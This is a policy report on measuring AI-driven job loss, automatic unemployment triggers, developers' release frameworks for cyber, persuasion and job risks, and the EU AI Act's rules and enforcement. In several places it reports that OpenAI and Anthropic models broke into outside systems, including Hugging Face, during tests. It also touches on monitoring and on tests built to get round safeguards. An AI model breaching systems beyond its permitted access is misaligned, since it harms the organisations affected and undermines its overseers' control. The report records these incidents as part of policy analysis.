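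Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. According to PolicySoup's *S. 3108 (119th) Bill Overview*, it would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, and how many they had hired, substantially because of AI. They would also report jobs left unfilled and workers retrained. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would publish the results, and the Department of Labor could later extend the requirement to some private companies, according to the Workplace Privacy Report.

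Counting unfilled jobs would be an improvement, since that is where the payroll data show the effect. But the bill depends on employers judging whether AI was the cause, which no company in New York was willing to do. When a translator leaves and the firm doesn't replace her, the manager may not know whether the reason was AI, a lost client or both.

Employers could report facts more reliably than causes. If a statistical agency knew how many people of each age a firm employed in each occupation, and how much the firm used AI, it could compare heavy users with similar firms that used little AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not do this because ADP removes firms' names from its data. The comparison would still be imperfect, because firms that adopt AI early differ from the rest, but it would not depend on what a company was willing to admit.

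These are the main US proposals, with the latest status found for each.

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff-notice question | Asks whether automation contributed to a mass layoff | In force since March 2025 |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Would require annual reports on AI from firms with more than 50 employees | Passed both houses in June 2026 and was awaiting the governor's signature in late August |
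| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Would require quarterly reports from public companies and federal agencies | Still in committee in September 2026 |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Would fund training and a stronger safety net with money from the AI industry | Before the Senate in September 2026 |
| Senator Ron Wyden's unemployment bill | Would double unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps | Introduced in October 2026 |

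The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) describes the New York act. Its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it on 27 August, according to the New York State Senate. Giella counts three states that require employers to disclose AI's role in layoffs. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* found six bills in Congress on AI and work in the year to March 2026. In July 2026, two senators, one from each party, also pushed for better data, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026).

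Governments have also begun to set up units to study AI's effects on work. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Department of Labor, and the British government announced a unit on AI and the future of work in January 2026. Unlike a reporting law, such a unit can bring together tax, payroll and survey records that no outside researcher is allowed to see. Its value depends on whether it gets those records and publishes its results even when they embarrass the government.

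### Help that starts automatically

Legislatures are slow, so some proposals would decide the response in advance and have an economic indicator trigger it. The US already does this with Extended Benefits, which since 1970 has lengthened unemployment insurance in states with high unemployment. Its triggers can take effect late and vary between states, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions as well.

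Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (June 2026) proposes a broader plan with three levels of response and uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger.

| Unemployment | Examples of the proposed response |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Training grants, tax credits for firms that retrain staff, investment accounts for all Americans |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for the worst-hit industries, rules to slow the pace of displacement |
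| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, perhaps paid for by new taxes on capital or on the use of AI |

The unemployment rate is a good trigger for financial help in several ways. The government publishes it every month, people understand it, and a company cannot change it by ticking a different box on a form. Help can also arrive without proof that AI caused a rise in unemployment, which matters because a translator who loses her job needs the money whether she lost it to AI or to a recession.

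It would have missed the clearest change so far. The shortfall among young workers was at most 12 jobs in 1,000 in the payroll sample. Even if every missing job had left somebody unemployed, the unemployment rate would have risen by only about one percentage point. But many young people take a different job, stay in education or stop looking for work, and the rate counts only people who are looking. Anthropic suggests also watching participation, underemployment and wages, but does not say what change in them should set off a response.

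A trigger can also come too late for the first people affected. Suppose a translator loses her job in January and receives 26 weeks of benefits, which end in July. If unemployment does not jump until October, a law that then doubles benefits to 52 weeks helps her only if it also reopens expired claims. A trigger based on hiring of young workers in exposed jobs might give an earlier warning, but it would also give more false alarms, because the monthly figures for small groups are noisy, and researchers still disagree about how much that measure has fallen.

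In April 2026, OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* similarly proposed cash, training and wage insurance that would expand when disruption from AI passes set thresholds. Unlike a trigger based on total unemployment, this would require someone to decide how much of the disruption was due to AI. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects to limiting help to workers in particular industries. It compares the idea to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, whose strict eligibility rules left many people out.

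### Developers' interest in the answer

AI companies supply much of the usage data, fund some of the research, and propose policies based on it. In June 2026, Anthropic announced an initial $200 million to study AI's effects on jobs and the economy (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*). OpenAI offered research grants of up to $100,000 and free use of its models for work on its policy ideas.

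AI developers can benefit commercially from forecasts of huge job losses, which advertise how powerful their products are, and from reassuring forecasts, which make restrictions seem unnecessary. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. A year later, according to Fortune (2026), he suggested that people might become far more productive by concentrating on the tenth of a job that AI could not do, but he returned to stronger warnings the next month. Unemployment was 4.0% eighteen months after the original forecast, whose five-year window ends in 2030.

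Critics think the proposals serve the companies' own interests. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, argues that OpenAI's paper presents the company as a responsible steward of the future it is selling, as it faces growing competition and prepares to go public. A safety net also leaves most of the work to governments and lets developers keep releasing models while legislators argue about how to pay for it.

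The criticism is fair about motives but doesn't show that the policies are bad. Anthropic says it is willing to pay higher taxes and would support rules to slow job displacement if unemployment reached about 10%, provided they applied to every company. That condition is sensible, but it means Anthropic gives up nothing under this offer until a government acts.

Outsiders cannot check a developer's usage logs, and a company could stop publishing its usage data if the results became embarrassing. In a March 2026 labour market study, Anthropic argued for choosing a method before large effects appear, so that later findings would be more reliable than explanations made up afterwards. Fixing the method in advance also makes it harder for a company to pick a flattering measure later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues provided a further check by comparing Anthropic's usage figures with payroll records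 that Anthropic does not control. Governments could make such checks routine by requiring every large developer to give a statistical agency the same usage data each quarter.

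## Can disinformation or job loss stop a release under developers' own rules?

Several leading AI developers have written rules for when to hold back a dangerous model. In 2026 OpenAI used its rules to delay and narrow a release because of the risk of cyberattacks. OpenAI removed disinformation from those rules in 2025, but Google DeepMind's rules cover it. None of these companies has a rule that makes job loss a reason to delay a release.

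### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a developer states in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous to release without protections. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by one of the people who developed the idea with METR in 2023, explains that the purpose was partly to pressure companies. A company that has publicly called a capability unsafe without certain protections has a strong reason to build them quickly.

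Most frameworks follow the same five steps. The examples in the table come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Step | What the developer has to settle | OpenAI's rules for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk category | Which dangers to track | Cybersecurity is one of three tracked categories, with biological and chemical weapons and AI self-improvement |
| Threshold | How capable is too capable | "High" if the model removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems by itself |
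| Test | Whether a model has crossed the threshold | Automated tests before release, followed by expert or outside testing if necessary |
| Safeguard | What protection the model then needs | Refusals, monitoring, or access only for trusted users |
| Decision | Who can approve the release | An internal safety group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them |

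OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, since an attacker may find a way around refusals. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find ways to improve its performance. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

The first step matters most for disinformation and jobs. Persuasion is no longer a tracked category in this framework, so the framework would not require OpenAI to delay a new model that it found to be extraordinarily persuasive.

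### How persuasion entered and left OpenAI's rules

OpenAI (2023) included persuasion as a tracked category in the first version of its framework, published that December. OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in each category. It could release a model only if the rating, after safeguards, was medium or lower, and could continue developing one only if the rating was high or lower.

OpenAI rated its o1 model medium on persuasion in 2024 and released it. A high rating would have meant that the model could persuade people about as well as a "country-wide change agent", someone able to shift opinion across a nation. A critical rating would have meant that it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests.

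The scale would have been hard to apply to the models of 2026. They beat champion debaters in typed conversations, but mainly because they wrote faster, and persuading paid volunteers one at a time is very different from changing public opinion across a country. OpenAI would have had to guess whether to rate such a model medium or high, and that guess would have determined whether it could release the model.

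OpenAI removed persuasion from its release rules in April 2025. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and that persuasion risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI kept other measures against political manipulation. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the Model Spec, a document on how the company's models should behave, as well as limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI also supports C2PA, a technical standard for recording where an image or video came from, and worked on state laws on the subject in Florida and California.

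Some of these measures affect a model before release, since OpenAI uses the Model Spec to decide what behaviour to train. But none sets a level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI must hold a model back. In June 2026, OpenAI's public policy agenda likewise listed deepfakes and workforce transition under "AI resilience", separately from its section on safety (OpenAI, 2026).

### Testing both risks against OpenAI's five criteria

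The 2025 framework introduced five criteria, all of which a risk must meet to become a tracked category. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit them but did not publish a verdict on each one. The verdicts below come from an independent analysis.

| Criterion | What it requires | A disinformation campaign | Mass job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable route from advanced AI to severe harm | Yes. A false report could start a riot or a panic | Yes. Employers could replace many workers at once |
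| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Partly. Tests can measure persuasion and cost, but not reach | Partly. Tests can measure the work a model does, but not employers' decisions |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Rarely | Possibly |
| Net new | Impossible at that scale, at that cost or for that group with the tools of about 2021 | Arguable. Governments could already run large campaigns, but small groups could not | Probably. Earlier software could not replace staff in so many office jobs |
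| Instantaneous or irremediable | Immediate harm, or harm that nobody could feasibly repair | Usually not, though a lie on election day may spread too late to correct | Usually not. It would probably take years, and governments could respond |

A disinformation campaign is most likely to meet all five criteria in a crisis. If a fake recording convinced one government that another had launched missiles, thousands of people could die before anyone exposed it. The campaigns that investigators have found so far fall far short of OpenAI's threshold.

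Job loss could reach the threshold much more easily. Suppose two million people, roughly one US worker in 80, lose jobs that pay $60,000 a year and take two years to find others. They would lose $240 billion in earnings (2 million × $60,000 × 2). It is less clear whether this counts as $240 billion of damage, because employers and their customers keep much of that money, and OpenAI's definition does not specify whether to subtract such gains.

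Even if the loss counts in full, it would probably fail the last criterion, because it would build up over years of separate decisions by employers. The criterion excludes most structural effects for the same reason. This exclusion is defensible in a framework for controlling releases, because a developer's veto is most useful when harm would arrive too quickly for anyone else to prevent it. Governments have time to act on slower harm, although they may not do so.

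People could disagree about whether job loss is "irremediable". Someone who expects AI to do nearly all office work could argue that retraining a redundant translator would be useless because she would have no safer office job to enter. But a government could tax the companies that gained and pay her an income, so the harm would be irremediable only if that were politically or practically impossible.

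OpenAI also seems to have applied the criteria less strictly to AI self-improvement, in which models speed up AI research. It kept this as a tracked category because rapid acceleration could have severe consequences that are hard to predict. The consequences of extreme persuasion are hard to predict too, but self-improvement could make other dangers arrive sooner, which is a reason to treat it differently.

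### The argument over dropping persuasion

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with much ordinary persuasion. But he argued that society could not cope with a model at the old critical level, which could talk almost anyone into acting against their interests. In his view, a preparedness framework exists to track such dangers long before they become real.

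OpenAI could have moved persuasion to its framework's "research categories" instead of removing it. These categories have no thresholds that would stop a release, but they commit the company to developing threat models and better tests. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks there because nobody can study them fully without classified information. Mowshowitz reported a suggestion from o3, one of OpenAI's own models, to restore persuasion at least as a research category. A model's output is weak evidence, but the suggestion is sensible because research would have required few resources and would not have delayed a release.

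Putting persuasion back on the tracked list would not guarantee that it could stop a release. Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't state how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI's leaders can also reject the internal safety group's advice.

In May 2026 OpenAI reintroduced the risk in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It describes three tiers of increasing capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, which has only a paragraph calling the approach "exploratory".

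The document also uses a far lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A fake announcement that caused a run on a bank might qualify. Mass job loss probably would not, however much it cost, because it would result from thousands of employers' separate decisions rather than a single incident.

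OpenAI promises not to release a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. But it estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the three risks other than manipulation, so it has no stated way to conclude that a model is too manipulative to release. It argues that monitoring after release often protects better against influence operations than testing beforehand.

That argument is fairly strong for the propagandist with ten thousand posts. A test before release cannot measure how many people will read them, while monitoring may reveal 50 accounts making suspiciously similar requests. The argument is weaker for a chatbot that is unusually good at changing minds, because researchers can measure its persuasiveness before release with a few thousand volunteers. Monitoring also does not work for open-weight models.

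### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own framework as a "critical capability level", its term for a threshold of severe risk. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

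The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still lists manipulation as one of three kinds of misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, the company runs "early warning" tests for each kind. It sets an alert threshold below the critical level to leave a margin for improvements before the next full assessment. If a model reaches the critical level, the company must argue in a written safety case that its safeguards reduce the risk enough. Otherwise it should not release the model.

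In principle, a finding about manipulation could therefore stop a release at Google DeepMind. The rule did not stop the release of Gemini 3 Pro, which the company first tested for how well it manipulated people, and King calls the threshold exploratory. The company also acknowledges in the framework that judgements about acceptable risk will often be partly subjective.

The threshold concerns how far a model can change beliefs and behaviour. A model that wrote no more persuasively than a person but cut the cost of ten thousand posts by 95% would be useful to propagandists, yet might never reach the threshold. The April version added lower "tracked" levels to catch significant risks earlier, but only for weapons and for dangers connected with AI research and misaligned models. Manipulation has no lower level, so a model that made influence operations moderately more effective would trigger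 no extra requirement.

### Anthropic and Meta

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for disinformation or jobs. Anthropic reserves the policy for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, and leaves other concerns to its rules for users and its research on social effects.

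The threshold for automated research does measure whether a model can replace workers. Anthropic's models would cross it if, for example, they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. OpenAI sets a similar threshold at the equivalent of giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Both companies set these thresholds out of concern about how fast AI would then improve, not about what would happen to the researchers.

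A developer could write the same kind of threshold for translators, and existing tests of paid work would help show when a model had crossed it. Choosing a safeguard would be harder. OpenAI can train a model to refuse to attack a power station and still sell it to nearly everyone, but if it protected translators by training the model to refuse translations, it would remove something its customers pay for. The remaining options are to release the model more slowly, charge more for it or warn the government early, and a rival could undo the first two.

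Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not disinformation or jobs. OpenAI credited Meta's framework with partly inspiring its own five criteria.

| Framework | Version | Disinformation or manipulation | Job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | April 2025, with a rewrite under way in August 2026 | Dropped | No threshold |
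| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Named, but with no tiers | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | April 2026 | One critical threshold | No threshold |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | July 2026 | No threshold | No threshold |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | 2025 | No threshold | No threshold |

### When a rival releases without safeguards

Delaying a model may achieve little if a competitor releases one that is just as dangerous. OpenAI's framework therefore allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the competitor's.

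Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95 of every 100 dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 60. OpenAI could lower its figure to 70, but not to 60. Two companies that followed this rule could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because neither could go below the other. But a company without such a rule could still weaken its safeguards, which would allow the others to weaken theirs.

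Google DeepMind considers from the start whether similar models are already public with few safeguards. If they are, it reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. This reasoning is particularly convenient when the risk is disinformation. A competitor could point out that Gemini 3 Pro complied with requests to argue for almost any extreme position in Kowal and colleagues' tests, and conclude that one more compliant model would make little difference.

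Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 to address the same problem. Earlier versions committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other companies did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace. It separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. Some of its commitments apply only when it is confident that the other relevant developers meet the same standard.

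GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that this is more honest than keeping promises the company would break under pressure, but warns that other developers may use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Both points are reasonable. Anthropic's reasoning is also a good argument for regulation, since a rule that applied to every developer would remove the competitive reason to go ahead.

Competition weakens the case for a developer acting alone even further when the concern is job loss. A developer that withheld a model to protect translators' jobs would protect them only until a competitor caught up.

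### What has delayed releases in practice

Worries about disinformation have affected some releases. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 partly because of them, and it later kept a waiting list for GPT-3 while it watched for misuse, including political deception. In March 2024 it gave only a small group of partners access to Voice Engine, which could clone a voice from a 15-second recording, and mentioned the risks in an election year. These are precedents, but GPT-2 and GPT-3 came before the company had a formal framework, and Voice Engine was a specialised tool that also posed an obvious fraud risk.

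No developer is widely known to have delayed a general-purpose model because of its expected effect on jobs. OpenAI's researchers suggested in 2022 that economic forecasts might influence release decisions, but the frameworks that followed did not include the idea.

The release of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 shows what can happen when a risk has a category, a threshold and a convincing test.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
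|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run under stricter security rules |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level, and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities |
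| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI made the first announcement in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the pause also followed an incident in which other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, so the framework was not the only cause.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them to run commands on the host computer. This evidence was unusually clear because an expert can check in the laboratory whether such an attack works. A persuasion test produces an average change of a few points, and an assessor still has to guess how many people a campaign would reach.

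OpenAI also had safeguards it could improve. In a set of tests designed to get round its cyber protections, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The company also extended its monitoring, which it estimated used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

OpenAI could restrict GPT-6 Astra's dangerous ability without withholding the whole model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions, while organisations in an access programme got the model first and paying ChatGPT customers were due to follow within days. A developer would find it much harder to restrict persuasion in this way, because a propagandist needs the same skill as a charity writing a fundraising letter.

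The process still depended heavily on OpenAI's own judgement. The 2025 framework required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI wrote the new standards and decided that Astra met them. It released the model 27 days after first raising the alarm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published with the model, makes seven main points about safety, none of them about persuasion or jobs.

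The framework may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it because models were reaching thresholds that had once been hypothetical. The changes OpenAI described concern monitoring, security and model alignment, which suggests that persuasion is not the priority.

Governments have also restricted models for security reasons. In June 2026, Anthropic had to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline because of a US government decision, not its own policy.

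### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

A developer could also restrict a model to its own staff. Outsiders could not misuse it then, but it could still cause harm. The Hugging Face break-in involved an unreleased OpenAI model, and Axios reported that Anthropic had found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during tests.

OpenAI acknowledges that developing and testing models inside the company becomes riskier as the models become more capable. It found that meeting stricter security standards for this work was expensive and delayed its research, so a developer that kept a model internal would still have to pay for safeguards.

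Keeping a model internal would also keep it from the propagandist and the translation firm, and translators might get more time to adjust. This benefit would be accidental and could end suddenly. If the company held a model back for two years and then released it, employers would get two years of improvements at once, the kind of shock that OpenAI's policy of gradual releases is supposed to prevent.

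A developer's internal use of a model can also affect people outside the company. A developer could run its own translation service on an unreleased model and take customers from a translation firm that has no access to the model. Google DeepMind requires its safeguards against manipulation only for outside releases, so a similar rule would not cover a developer that used its own model to influence public opinion. Outside researchers would find both effects harder to study because they could not test the model.

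## What can governments require before release?

The European Union requires developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of large-scale manipulation before release, and China tests how chatbots answer political questions before the public can use them. In the United States, federal testing is voluntary and focuses on national security. None of these governments requires developers to forecast job losses before release.

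### Taking one model through the EU's rules

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places extra duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in July 2025. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the full text. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta has not, but it still has to obey the Act.

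Suppose the developer of the model that writes good Polish wants to release it in the EU and follows the Code. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Step | What the developer must do | What this might mean for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Include four fixed risks, and look for others using a wider list | Harmful manipulation is included automatically, but job loss only if the developer adds it |
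| Write scenarios | Describe how each risk could lead to harm | A campaign uses thousands of chatbot accounts to argue with Polish voters |
| Evaluate | Run the best available tests | Volunteers talk to the model, which moves their opinions by 9 points |
| Estimate | Judge how likely and how severe the harm is | "Unlikely, but high impact" |
| Decide | Compare the results with limits set in advance, leaving a safety margin | The limit is 10 points and the margin is 2, so the model needs more safeguards |
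| Report | Send the AI Office, which enforces the rules, a Model Report | The report justifies the release and includes sample conversations from the tests |

The tests have to show what a determined propagandist could get the model to do. Evaluators therefore need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and must be at least as good at drawing out its abilities as the people likely to misuse it. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is long enough for a persuasion experiment but not for measuring how long the effect lasts. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the model is no riskier than an earlier one that went through the process or the developer can't find qualified evaluators.

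For each of the four fixed risks, the developer must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The Code allows other criteria only for risks outside these four. OpenAI signed the Code, but its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 has no such levels for manipulation, which on a plain reading falls short of what it agreed to. Google DeepMind's single critical threshold comes closer to meeting the requirement.

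If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, and then assess it again. However, the developer chooses the limits and judges the results. CSET (2025) argues that setting limits in advance at least stops a company from relaxing them just before launch. It also criticises how little the public sees, because developers must publish summaries of their reports only when needed to assess or reduce a risk.

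The Model Report is a notification, so the developer does not have to wait for a reply before releasing the model. The AI Office must normally receive the report by the time the model goes on the market, but it can let a developer acting in good faith send the full version up to 15 business days late if the developer sends a shorter one first. If the developer released the model on Monday 1 March 2027, the full report might not arrive until 22 March. By then, the propagandist could have used the model to produce ten thousand posts, which takes about ten days.

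### Why the Code names manipulation but not employment

The AI Act defines "systemic" risk differently from earlier surveys of AI risk, which counted job losses as systemic. Under the Act, a risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. A slow fall in hiring might therefore not count as a systemic risk, even though a cyberattack by one criminal group could.

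The European Commission's *Recital 110*, in the Act's preamble, mentions disinformation, false content, and harm to democratic processes and to "public and economic security", but not employment. It also lists dangers that "international approaches" had already identified. The Code's drafters took such approaches into account when they chose the four fixed risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

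When developers look for further risks, the Code requires them to draw on a long list of examples, including "economic security", privacy, the environment and concentration of power. In EU policy, economic security usually means protection against fragile supply chains and dependence on hostile countries. A developer could interpret the term to include mass unemployment, but the Code does not require this.

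A developer would also have good arguments for leaving out translators' jobs. Free software and older models already translate, so the loss of this work is not clearly specific to the most advanced models. That argument would be weaker for a model that could replace whole teams doing work no earlier model could manage. Several of the characteristics the Code lists to help identify a systemic risk also fit attacks better than gradual changes. These include whether the harm could arrive faster than anyone could respond and whether a few people could cause it. Job loss would usually take years and involve thousands of employers, though it fits other characteristics, such as growing with a model's reach.

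The Code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or important decision-makers. The definition particularly emphasises multi-turn conversations in which people may not realise that someone is influencing them. It clearly covers a chatbot that secretly campaigns among voters. It may also cover the propagandist's posts, though a test of persuasiveness alone would not measure how cheap they are to produce.

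The Act deals with work mainly through its rules for particular products. It classes software as high-risk if it helps employers recruit, promote or dismiss people, and requires checks before the software goes on sale. The checks cover whether the software treats workers fairly, but not how many workers an employer needs. Amendments have postponed the rules until December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

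### How the list changed, and who objected

The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, included manipulation and large-scale discrimination in its main list of risks. The third draft, in March 2025, kept manipulation there but moved discrimination to a list of risks that developers only had to consider. Digital rights groups complained that this made fundamental rights optional. Several members of the European Parliament who had helped to write the Act objected too, arguing that a voluntary code should not narrow a law that elected politicians had agreed. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, left the drafting process because it thought the Code did too little to protect access to reliable information.

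The final version partly met these objections. Developers must now search for risks to fundamental rights and to society, and assess any systemic risk they find. But they still decide whether they have found one, and they have little reason to discover a risk that would delay their product.

Industry had the opposite complaint. Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main rules. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes a wider complaint that the law makes companies hire lawyers instead of engineers, and suggests that some advanced models may reach Europe a few weeks later than other markets.

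The experts who led the safety chapter shared part of this concern. They had assumed that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or add other criteria so that the rules would still cover only the most advanced models. For those few companies, a delay of a few weeks seems reasonable if the assessment is good. The harder problem with manipulation is that nobody has yet shown how to choose the right limit.

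### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

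The Commission can also take a model off the market. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. This power is strong over hosted models but much weaker over open weights.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and the Commission did not name the recipients (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). In October the press reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer's incidents, in which their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already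 handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, it would only confirm that it was assessing the replies.

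The subjects the Commission has publicly described do not include manipulation or employment. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, had warned in August against focusing all enforcement on cyberattacks and loss of control. She told Euronews that priorities should not be based on headlines. Starting with incidents that have already happened is reasonable, but a successful influence operation may never produce one as visible as a break-in.

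The AI Office also has few people for the job. Soares reported in July that its safety team had 38 staff, while the experts behind the Code's safety chapter had called for 100. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, argued for concentrating on the few companies with the most capable models. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several organisations and researchers also warned that the most demanding rules depend on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to check those claims, for example by verifying evaluation results.

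### Can the EU act before a model is released?

The EU AI Act applies to a developer once it has placed a model on the EU market (Bird & Bird, *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*), and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. This makes the Commission's power to evaluate models before release less clear than Stan (2026) describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For the same reason, lawyers have questioned whether the Commission can punish OpenAI and Anthropic for what their models did during tests. People familiar with the investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

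Several rules apply before release. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, developers should estimate the computing power for a large training run before it starts, and notify the Commission if the total will exceed the threshold. The Code also requires signatories to finish their safety framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market and to run lighter tests throughout development. The Commission may therefore know that a powerful model is coming, even if it has no clear right to test it.

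Some internal use may also count as placing a model on the market. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* lists certain internal processes among the Commission's examples. The Commission's guidelines cover processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A developer that ran its own translation business on an unreleased model, for example, would probably have to follow the Act even though no customer could use the model directly. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, has also argued that the Act can apply to systems that companies use only internally.

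In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, urged companies to release their newest models only after successful safety tests (Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)). She could only urge them because the Act gives the Commission no general power to approve models before release. The Commission's strongest powers start when a model reaches the market, so the developer decides whether to release it.

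### Labels on AI content

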